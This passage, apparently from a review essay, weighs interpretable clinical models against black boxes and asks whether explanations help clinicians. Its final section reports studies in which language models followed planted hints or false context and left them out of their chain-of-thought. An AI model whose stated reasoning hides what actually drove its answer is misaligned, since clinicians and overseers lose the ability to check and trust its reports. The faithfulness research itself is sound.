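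Noise also depends on the model's inputs. An outcome that looks random given only age and blood pressure may be much more predictable from a scan, and a complex model might make better use of the scan than a simple one. The theory compares only models with the same inputs.

The 2019 paper offers a practical test of whether to search for a good interpretable model, which is harder than running several standard methods. If the standard methods all perform about equally well on new patients, the set is probably large, and the search is likely to be worthwhile.

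### Tables of patient data

For years the main evidence on patient records was *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019). It covered 71 studies, published between January 2016 and August 2017, that had built clinical prediction models with both logistic regression and machine learning. Of these, 58 reported enough AUCs to allow 282 comparisons. The reviewers rated a comparison at high risk of bias if it had any of five faults, such as testing a model on data used to build it or giving the two methods different inputs.

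They measured differences in the logit of the AUC, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), because the AUC itself cannot exceed 1. The last column translates the results for a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.75:

| Comparisons | Number | Average advantage of machine learning (95% interval) | Machine learning's AUC if logistic regression has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 |
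| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 |

Machine learning had an advantage only where the comparison was unfair or poorly described. One likely reason is that flexible methods gain more when information about the test patients leaks into training. In the fair comparisons, machine learning could still have been slightly better or slightly worse on average, since the interval corresponds to an AUC between 0.71 and 0.78.

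The review is also dated, and it didn't quite compare interpretable models with black boxes. Twenty-two of the 26 studies with neural networks used a single hidden layer, which is very small by later standards. Half of the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer, and the review excluded images and signals. It counted single decision trees as machine learning, although many such trees are interpretable, and single trees did worse than every other machine-learning method.

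Later comparisons have used stronger interpretable models and stronger black boxes. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024; journal version 2025), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned all of them thoroughly, in 68,500 runs, and found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This refutes the claim that interpretable models must be less accurate. But the datasets were general benchmarks, so a hospital still has to measure the difference for its own patients.

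*Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* used hospital records to predict deaths and length of stay. It reported that the additive models' AUCs were 0.002 to 0.009 below those of the best black boxes, and that the additive models remained competitive with just 2.2% of the patient features. In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults with HIV, logistic regression had the highest AUC of the main models, though random forests and a method that looks up similar patients came close.

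A review of stroke models gives less clear evidence. Surgeons can often remove a clot from a blocked brain artery, but some patients do badly even after blood flow returns, and doctors would like to predict which ones. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* found an average AUC of 0.83 for regression models (range 0.78 to 0.87) and 0.81 for machine-learning models (range 0.65 to 0.98). The review still describes machine learning as "generally superior or equivalent", presumably because some studies tried both methods on the same patients and found small gains from machine learning. The averages come from different studies with different patients, so they can't show which type of model predicts better. The wide range for machine learning probably reflects small samples, as the review suggests, and an AUC of 0.98 from a small study deserves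 suspicion.

Choosing an interpretable model also takes some trial and error. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets but did not compare them with black boxes. For numerical outcomes, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas were usually best. For yes-or-no outcomes, which include most clinical predictions, no method ranked consistently above the others, and the size and other features of the data didn't reliably indicate which would predict best. So a hospital that gets disappointing results from one interpretable model has learned little about how others would perform. The researchers also deleted every record with a missing value, which would be impossible in most hospitals.

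Tabular foundation models are the newest challenge to interpretable models. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network called TabPFN on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, it uses the records with known outcomes to predict the rest in one pass, without further training. TabPFN is an unusually opaque black box because the calculation for one patient uses the records of all the others.

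On tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN beat well-tuned boosted trees, previously the leading method. With AUCs rescaled so that the best method for each table scores 1 and the worst scores 0, TabPFN averaged 0.952 and CatBoost, its strongest rival, averaged 0.822. If the methods' original AUCs on a table ran from 0.80 to 0.85, a gap of 0.13 on this scale would be less than 0.007 in AUC. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) also found in *TabArena* that foundation models excel on smaller data sets, while boosted trees remain strong. Small tables are common in medicine, so TabPFN could be a useful benchmark. If its AUC on a hospital's own records is only 0.005 higher than a short score's, the hospital loses little accuracy by using the score, whereas a gap of 0.05 means the score is missing predictive information.

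### A fall-risk score that lost to a black box

Nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals assess each patient's risk of falling once per shift with a scoring system of 18 yes-or-no items. Experts chose the points. Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, used records of about 54,000 hospital stays to find better points while keeping the form and its cut-offs. Their method, constrained score optimisation, doesn't allow negative points, and an older age group can never get fewer points than a younger one. They compared the result with XGBoost, a popular program that adds up many decision trees:

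| Model | AUC, the form's 18 items | AUC, with 22 more facts from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Old points | 0.86 | – |
| Constrained score | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| XGBoost | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The black box performed better by 0.03 with either set of inputs. The new points closed more than half the gap between the old tool and XGBoost, which suggests much of the old tool's weakness came from badly chosen points.

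Among 1,000 patients with the same mix as the study, 408 would be at high risk and 592 at low risk. At a cut-off of 6 points, the old tool and the constrained score (with the extra facts) would each catch 95% of the high-risk patients and miss about 20. The old tool would wrongly flag 272 of the low-risk patients (46%), and the constrained score would wrongly flag 195 (33%), which is 77 fewer.

If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, XGBoost's increase in AUC from 0.91 to 0.94 would spare roughly another 65 patients a false flag at the same sensitivity. The same assumption predicts that the first step would spare 86 patients, and the measured figure was 77, so the assumption is probably not far wrong. An AUC difference of 0.03 can therefore matter a good deal on a busy ward, where false flags mean extra rounds for nurses and less walking for patients.

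The study's design weakens this result, though. Only 498 of the stays, fewer than 1%, included a fall, and nurses' precautions had presumably prevented others, so the researchers defined high risk by how many intensive precautions a patient received, such as bed alarms or constant observation. Patients counted as high-risk if they received at least six of these within three-day windows covering at least half of their stay, and as low-risk if they received no more than one. The comparison left out most patients in between, who are the hardest to judge. The models also used each item's average over the whole stay, which isn't known when a patient arrives. XGBoost was better at recognising patients whom nurses had treated as high-risk, but it may not be better at predicting falls.

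The results for patients who fell are less impressive than the AUCs. Of the 498 patients who fell, the old tool had put 183 in its top category, and the constrained score put 249 there. But the constrained score also put about 13,200 patients in that category overall, compared with 7,300 before, and the share of them who fell dropped from 2.5% to 1.9%. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from labelling more patients as high-risk.

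Because the score is readable, anyone can also see that a fall in the six months before admission, which used to earn five points, now earns none. That may accurately reflect how nurses assign precautions, but a nurse would want to know why a recent fall adds nothing before accepting the score as a measure of risk. XGBoost was trained on the same target, and its higher AUC would not have led anyone to ask.

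The comparison may also have understated how well both kinds of model can predict. The researchers chose XGBoost's settings after only "preliminary exploration", so a better-tuned version might have had a larger lead. The constrained score had to keep the old cut-offs and could not include combinations of items, so a generalised additive model with pairs of items might have come closer to XGBoost. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues argue that their score is more robust, because its points changed little when they redefined high risk, while the importance of XGBoost's leading input ranged from 11% to 35%. These results show how stable the points and importance values were, but not which model's predictions held up better.

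### Images, waveforms and free text

The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model is easier to find with images. *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk* (Yala, Mikhael and colleagues, 2021) introduced Mirai, a neural network that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a screening mammogram. In a later test at seven hospitals in five countries, Mirai had a concordance index (a version of the AUC that accounts for when each cancer appeared) between 0.75 and 0.84.

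Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, suspected that Mirai relied largely on differences between the two breasts. They kept its early layers, which turn each image into a grid of features, and replaced the rest with a simple comparison. The new model, AsymMirai, lines up the left and right breasts, finds the place where their features differ most and bases the risk on that difference. A radiologist can see which place it chose. The researchers tested both models on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 women:

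| Prediction | Mirai's AUC | AsymMirai's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer within one year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Cancer within five years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The paper calls the two models' performance similar, which understates the difference. Both differences were statistically significant. In 1,000 pairs of women, where one will have cancer within a year and the other won't, Mirai would give the higher risk score to the wrong woman in about 160 pairs and AsymMirai in about 210. The correlation between their risk scores was about 0.7, so they often ranked the same woman differently. AsymMirai did much better in women for whom it had picked out the same tissue year after year, with an AUC of 0.92 for three-year risk. There were only 183 of these women, so the result is worth following up but isn't yet a reason to prefer AsymMirai.

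AsymMirai is also less accurate than Mirai and still not fully interpretable. The features it compares come from Mirai's neural network, so it is another black box in which only the last step is interpretable.

Rudin attributes the strength of neural networks in vision to the low noise in such problems. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so a complex model has a right answer to find. This explanation fits the detection of an existing tumour but fits Mirai less well, because nobody can know from a mammogram exactly who will develop cancer in four years. The theory also requires that simple models be able to come close to the good complex ones, and this condition seems more important here, because no short formula in separate pixels comes close to a network that recognises tissue.

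For waveforms, whether an interpretable model can match a black box depends on whether experts have already named the important patterns. The seizure score 2HELPS2B needs only six items because neurologists can recognise those patterns in an EEG. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) automated the recognition in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal–Injury Continuum Using Interpretable Machine Learning*, using a network that compares each new recording with stored examples. It did better than a comparable network without that step, so the readable comparison didn't reduce accuracy, although the features used to make it remained opaque.

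Electrocardiograms can contain information that nobody has described. Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, trained a neural network to detect a weakly pumping heart from an ordinary electrocardiogram, with an AUC of 0.93. Cardiologists don't normally diagnose this condition from an electrocardiogram, so they have no list of findings to turn into a short score.

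Black boxes most clearly outperform interpretable models on free text. A logistic regression on word counts is readable, but it may treat "no sign of pneumonia" much like "sign of pneumonia". Language models handle such phrases far better, but they use billions of weights that nobody can follow. A hospital can use a language model to extract named facts from a note, then enter those facts into a scoring system. Staff can check each fact against the note, but the extraction remains a black box.

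### Weak baselines and missing tests

Many published comparisons used a poor version of at least one method. In Christodoulou and colleagues' 2019 review, only seven of the 71 studies checked whether a logistic regression needed curves for inputs such as age, and 63 never mentioned combinations of inputs. Another review, *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, reports the problem beyond those studies. A black box may beat a model that fits straight lines only because the relationship is curved, and a generalised additive model could have captured that curve. The black boxes often weren't tested well either. For the most common methods, at least half of the studies in the 2019 review didn't clearly explain how they had chosen the settings, and flexible models can predict badly with the wrong ones.

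Small samples affect both simple and complex models. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* examined logistic regressions published in 2020. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, a review of cancer models, found the same weakness in machine learning and warned that it may do more harm there. With few patients, a simple model may predict better only because the complex one had too little data. A small hospital then has good reason to use the simple model, but the result may not hold for a national database.

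Selective reporting is harder to measure. Rudin recalls that papers on noisy problems were full of tiny improvements, and suspects that some came from preparing the data differently for some methods or repeating an experiment until it gave the desired result. She is criticizing people who promote complex methods, but advocates of interpretable models have similar incentives. Rudin, who has long campaigned for such models, co-wrote both Rashomon papers and *AsymMirai*. Mathias Kraus, a co-author of Kruschel and colleagues' comparison, also helped develop one of the additive models that did best in it. TabPFN's developers also tested their own model. These ties don't show that the results are wrong, but independent researchers have more reason to tune the losing method properly.

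External validation is rare for either kind of model. Only seven of the 71 studies in the 2019 review did any, and most of those used later patients from the same source. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, judged 148 of 171 analyses of machine-learning models to be at high risk of bias. The fall-risk study tested its models only on patients from the three hospitals that supplied the training data. Internal tests may overstate the accuracy of black boxes in particular, since a flexible model can exploit more patterns specific to one hospital, as Zech and colleagues' X-ray network did. A black box's lead of 0.03 could shrink or disappear at another hospital. It could also grow if the interpretable model depended on a cut-off that suited only the first hospital.

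The evidence gap is even larger for calibration, which 56 of the 71 studies didn't address. Since the AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, equal AUCs are weak evidence that a hospital can replace one model with the other.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, want researchers to focus on data quality instead of comparing the two kinds of model. Epic's first sepsis model supports their case, since its AUC fell by 0.34 when researchers excluded scores that might reflect doctors' own suspicions of sepsis. Replacing a good interpretable model with a black box has rarely changed the AUC by a fifth of that amount.

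## Do explanations help clinicians decide better?

An AUC measures a model's performance without a clinician involved. In hospitals, a clinician usually sees the prediction and then decides, so an explanation could help even if it doesn't change the model's accuracy. Researchers test this by giving people advice with and without an explanation.

Studies of explanations measure four outcomes but often merge them. Trust is people's willingness to rely on the model, and understanding is their ability to predict what it will do. The other two are how often people decide correctly when the model is right and how often they catch its mistakes.

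Combining decisions on correct and incorrect advice into one accuracy figure can hide a drop in the number of errors doctors catch. Suppose a model gives correct advice for 900 of 1,000 patients. Doctors who see only the advice decide correctly for 810 of those 900 and catch 40 of the 100 errors, which makes 850 correct decisions. An explanation that makes all the advice more convincing might raise the 810 to 837 and cut the 40 to 20. The total would rise to 857, although doctors would catch half as many errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) showed participants only correct advice, so the improvement it reported could not reveal such a loss.

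### A model that people could see in full

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues directly tested whether people catch an interpretable model's mistakes. They ran four experiments on apartment prices, with 3,800 participants from the general public.

In the first experiment, 998 people saw a linear formula's predictions of apartment prices and 252 had no model. The formula used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people also saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while the rest saw only the predicted price. Every group with a model saw the same prediction for each apartment, so any difference in behaviour between these groups came from the display.

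People who saw the weights of the two-input formula were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-input formula as a black box had in theirs, but they followed its predictions no more closely. On ordinary apartments, people with a model estimated prices better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's estimates.

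To test error detection, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its predicted price far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this price than those who couldn't. The result was the same when 750 new participants did the task with prices a tenth as high.

One possible reason is information overload, since people busy reading weights may overlook an odd layout. Another is that participants first had to guess the model's prediction, and those who could work out its inflated price may have stuck close to that guess. The last experiment, with 800 people, left out the guess, but those who saw the weights still corrected the price less. The gap was no longer significant when a red message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which supports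 the overload theory. The gap was also not significant in an experiment where people estimated every price before they heard about the model.

The experiments also contain a point in favour of interpretable models. Seeing the weights helped the researchers find a fault in the formula, although it hindered participants who were trying to price an apartment. The researchers could design the misleading apartment because they saw from the weights that the formula would overvalue bathrooms.

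### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps over chest X-rays, a form of post hoc explanation, help clinicians detect errors. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the cases came with an AI prediction, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The Hospitalist reports that 231 clinicians saw predictions alone and another 226 saw predictions with explanations.

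Clinicians working without AI were correct about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when heat maps explained its output. Models the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points. One of these tended to find pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted low bone density, which is common at that age but irrelevant to pneumonia. The university reports that such explanations did not help clinicians regain the lost accuracy.

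This is evidence against the third premise of the safety argument, that reviewers who see a shortcut will recognise it as an error. The heat maps did highlight the shortcut, but a clinician who sees a bright patch over a bone still has to work out, in the middle of a diagnosis, that the model is estimating the patient's age.

### Small gains in skin cancer and insulin dosing

Two recent studies found that clinicians did somewhat better with explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to classify 16 skin images each, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw the images with only an AI diagnosis, and later with the diagnosis, a description of the visual feature that supported it and the region where it appeared. Their balanced accuracy (the average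 of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or about one more correct diagnosis in every 36. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The overall gain was statistically significant, but the rise from 84.0% to 86.3% among the 25 dermatologists who worked with a dedicated eye-tracking device was not. Everyone saw the explained version second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but a comparison group that saw the plain diagnosis twice would have been a better safeguard. Agreement with the AI also rose slightly, from 644 to 658 of the 753 readings with eye-tracking data. Some dermatologists may simply have followed the AI more often, which helps as long as the AI is usually right.

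These explanations were post hoc in that the network produced its diagnosis and its list of skin features through separate outputs, so a feature shown on the screen was not necessarily the reason for the diagnosis.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a treatment recommendation. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients with type 2 diabetes, first alone, then with a neural network's suggested dose, and finally with that dose and a post hoc list of reasons based on a form of Shapley value. The rounds were at least a week apart.

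| | Alone | With suggested dose | With dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the experts' dose (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Average confidence (out of 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The explanation had no statistically significant effect on accuracy beyond that of the suggested dose, and practice may again explain any difference. Confidence rose at every step, even among the four more experienced clinicians, whose accuracy hardly changed.

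In ten cases, He and colleagues kept the suggested dose but shuffled the reasons so that they contradicted medical knowledge, without telling the clinicians. The benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for the less experienced group. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't show how much worse the doses became. Still, the result suggests that clinicians read explanations and that a bad one can make good advice less useful.

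The study's good explanations could also hide flaws in the network. For one patient, the original method counted a recent dose cut followed by higher blood sugar as a reason to give less insulin. Experts considered this medically wrong, so the researchers added a rule that made the explanation list it as a reason to give more. Such rules changed only the explanations, not the network. Experts then rated 74% of the listed reasons as fully correct, up from 53%. But if the network really had lowered the dose for a bad reason, the corrected explanation would hide it. A method like this could have hidden the asthma rule in the pneumonia model while asthmatic patients still got a low predicted risk.

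### Explanations from a language model

A language model can write its explanation in ordinary sentences, which should be easier to check than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short text and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a 2023 language model: a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

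| What radiologists saw | Model's accuracy | Gain over working alone (points) | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and it was significantly larger than the gain from the brief answer.

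Part of this advantage came from better advice. The step-by-step version was right in one more of the 20 cases than the brief answer, so a radiologist who solved that case only because of the advice would gain five percentage points. Spitzer and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored about 90% with the brief answer and 94% with the step-by-step version, but the effect was not significant. The researchers argue that this comparison leaves out the cases where advice mattered most. A statistical analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the step-by-step version.

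Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot errors, but the table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the brief answer. They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty (94%) than when it was sound (91%). Faulty reasoning should have made them hesitate if they were checking each step, although some may have recognised the diagnosis from the scan and ignored the text. The reasoning's clearest benefit was that more radiologists followed correct advice. As models improve, that benefit grows, but errors become rarer and perhaps harder to notice.

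### A review of 51 imaging studies

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. In 33 of them, ten or fewer clinicians took part. The reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. They counted the results separately for each outcome, including only studies that measured it directly:

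| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The favourable figures for understanding rely heavily on questionnaires. One of the better studies tested how well 27 ophthalmologists understood six kinds of AI output, and they often understood less than they thought.

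The count of positive results for diagnostic decisions is also too high, because some studies compared explained AI with no AI. In one of the studies counted as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. Nearly all the improvement came from the predictions, and the additional gain with the maps was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed after seeing the maps, 31% were wrong.

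Only four of the 51 studies took place in clinics with real patients. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Another of the four did find a significant improvement in diagnosis across three centres.

Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations based on examples, such as similar past cases or an image altered to change the prediction. Their strongest evidence is a randomised study of 118 people, who preferred altered images to LIME and another kind of map and reported more trust in them. But the participants were not experts, and their preference does not show that altered images improve diagnosis. The studies that measured clinicians' decisions were small. In one, 16 clinicians who saw similar cases improved from 78.8% to 80.9%.

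Nearly all this evidence is about post hoc explanations. Heat maps and other methods that score parts of the input appeared in 37 of the 51 studies, and only four studies used models with built-in explanations. For images, even those models depend on a neural network. The closest test of a fully interpretable model is therefore the apartment-price experiments, whose participants were not clinicians. A bedside score such as 2HELPS2B might work better than a formula on a screen, because doctors have to examine the evidence for each item and add up the points themselves. Testing this would require an experiment with clinicians and a score that is sometimes wrong.

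### Why an explanation can mislead

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It can occur without an explanation, as it did with the biased X-ray models. Explanations are supposed to reduce it but often don't. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details made them less likely to accept wrong suggestions. In an eye-tracking study, doctors didn't spend more time looking at the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe, so they may not have used them to check the advice.

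A second mechanism is false reassurance. A doctor may trust a prediction just because it comes with reasons, whatever those reasons are. In a study of six clinicians, explanations raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. The clinicians in the insulin study also became more confident, without a clear gain in accuracy.

Longer explanations can add to the problem by overloading clinicians. When 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer images, their accuracy fell as the researchers added tumour locations and more detailed confidence scores to the AI's output. Chanda and colleagues suspect that overload also affected their earlier study, which displayed every explanation, including doubtful ones, and found no significant gain. Their 2025 study displayed only the most confident explanation, but the classifier had also improved, so they can't be sure that the shorter display made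 the difference.

A long list of diagnoses seems to mislead doctors in another way. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop looking for others. Their list lacked the right diagnosis in four of the 20 cases.

Explanations seem more likely to help when they make people compare possibilities. In one small study, ten clinicians were more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI when they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. There is also some evidence from members of the public, who interpreted radiology reports in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*. When both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the reasons for the AI's answer shifted their judgements towards the right one.

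### Flags, warnings and deciding first

A simpler way for hospitals to guard against wrong advice is to have the AI system describe a finding without prescribing an action. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, recruited 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers varied the men's race and religion at random.

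Without AI, clinicians were no more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. When they received recommendations from a deliberately biased language model, the odds of calling the police became 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. If clinicians would call the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 means they would do so for about 40% of African-American men.

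Other clinicians saw the same biased output as a flag for risk of violence, with no recommended action. Their odds ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, and neither differed significantly from 1. This is encouraging, although the margins of error for the two formats overlap for African-American men. Unbiased output also had less effect as a flag than as a recommendation. A recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians would do so by 2.74, compared with 1.57 for a flag.

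Warnings about error are even easier to provide. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first, 175 students diagnosed an invented disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in pictures of tissue. An AI with a systematic bias advised them on 60 pictures, and they then classified 25 more alone. Students who had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its errors less than students who had read that it was right 80% of the time, and they were less likely to repeat those errors when working alone. A general warning about AI errors and biases also made students less likely to repeat the errors on their own.

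But in the third experiment, people who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI. The task is easy to do unaided, so the AI's correct advice added little to offset the harm from its mistakes. It could offset more of that harm in a difficult diagnosis. As far as these studies show, no trial has compared a warning with an explanation among clinicians using the same model. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together, so a warning may not need to help much to do better than an explanation.

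Another option is to ask clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend this because it makes people look at the case first. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Doctors who decide first may be better protected from a model's errors but less willing to learn from it when it is right.

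## Can the written reasoning of a language model be relied on?

A language model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, although the explanation reads like a description of the model's own working. A neural network calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Many current systems write their reasoning first, as a "chain of thought". This text becomes part of the input for the answer and can affect it. But the input still contains the whole question, and the network may get from there to the answer by calculations that never appear in the text. Training rewards reasoning that looks sound and ends in a correct answer. A textbook argument for pneumonia can meet both conditions without describing what produced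 the diagnosis. A Shapley value is at least calculated from the model's behaviour, while no formula connects a written rationale to the calculation behind the answer.

### Three separate checks

Suppose a language model reads the record of a breathless patient and suggests a blood clot in the lungs. Its rationale mentions a long flight, a fast pulse and low oxygen, and cites a guideline that recommends a CT scan. There are three things to check:

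- Is the rationale medically correct? A doctor can judge from experience that these signs suggest a clot.
- Do the sources support it? Someone has to open the record and the guideline and look.
- Is it faithful? The record might also contain a night-shift note reading "probably a clot", without which the model would have suggested pneumonia. Finding this out means running the model again without the note.

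A rationale can pass the first two checks and fail the third. This patient may come to no harm, since the diagnosis is right. But if a later patient's night-shift note is wrong, the model may produce an equally convincing rationale for the wrong diagnosis. A faithful rationale that contains a medical error can be safer, since a doctor has a chance of spotting the error.

### The hint test

To test faithfulness, researchers usually ask a model the same question twice, the second time adding a detail that should not matter, such as a hint that a wrong option is correct. If the model switches to that option, the hint influenced its answer, and the researchers check whether its rationale mentions the hint. This tests only one detail, so a model that passes may still give rationales that are unfaithful about others.

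*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made this test well known. The prompts biased the models toward an answer, either by making option A correct in every worked example or by having the user suggest an answer. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude fell by up to 36 percentage points on 13 sets of reasoning problems. Of the 426 rationales the researchers read for answers that followed the bias, only one mentioned it.

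Those models are long obsolete, but *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested newer ones trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so a detailed rationale isn't necessarily more faithful.

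Tests with medical questions have found the same problem. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, and they answered 86% to 92% correctly. The models chose a wrong option 74% to 85% of the time when a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" pointed to it. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it in 51% of cases, but Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the others. Turpin's trick of always putting the correct answer in the same position had almost no effect on these models, perhaps because they are more robust or because the questions were easier.

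A bare hint is an artificial test, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat it as one. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared it with something closer to a bad medical record. They added one sentence to each of 8,627 questions, either a made-up clinical claim that favoured a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. They then checked the visible answers to 1,153 of the questions for any mention of the added sentence:

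| Model | Chose the wrong option: false claim | Chose the wrong option: bare assertion | Answer omitted the false claim | Answer omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The assertion influenced every model more than the false claim did, and the answers mentioned it less often. GPT-5.4 left the assertion out of 87% of its answers, and 61% of those answers followed it. GPT-5.4 therefore gave the wrong answer without mentioning the cause in about 53% of cases. With false claims, this happened in only about 1% of cases, because nearly all the answers that left out the claim had rejected it.

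The assertion raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, compared with 4 when it was attributed to the patient. Doubting a patient's guess is reasonable, but mistakes in real records often come from clinicians. Linzmayer and Elhadad give the example of a wrong diagnosis that staff copy from note to note until it looks like established history.

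### Removing the stated reasons

Researchers can also delete from the question a fact that the rationale cites and see whether the answer changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models this way on 150 medical exam questions. In one case, GPT-4o mini attributed a newborn's condition to DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Deleting the baby's small jaw and cleft palate from the question did not change the answer, but deleting the heart defect did. Across all the questions, only 23.3% of the concepts the models cited changed the answer when deleted.

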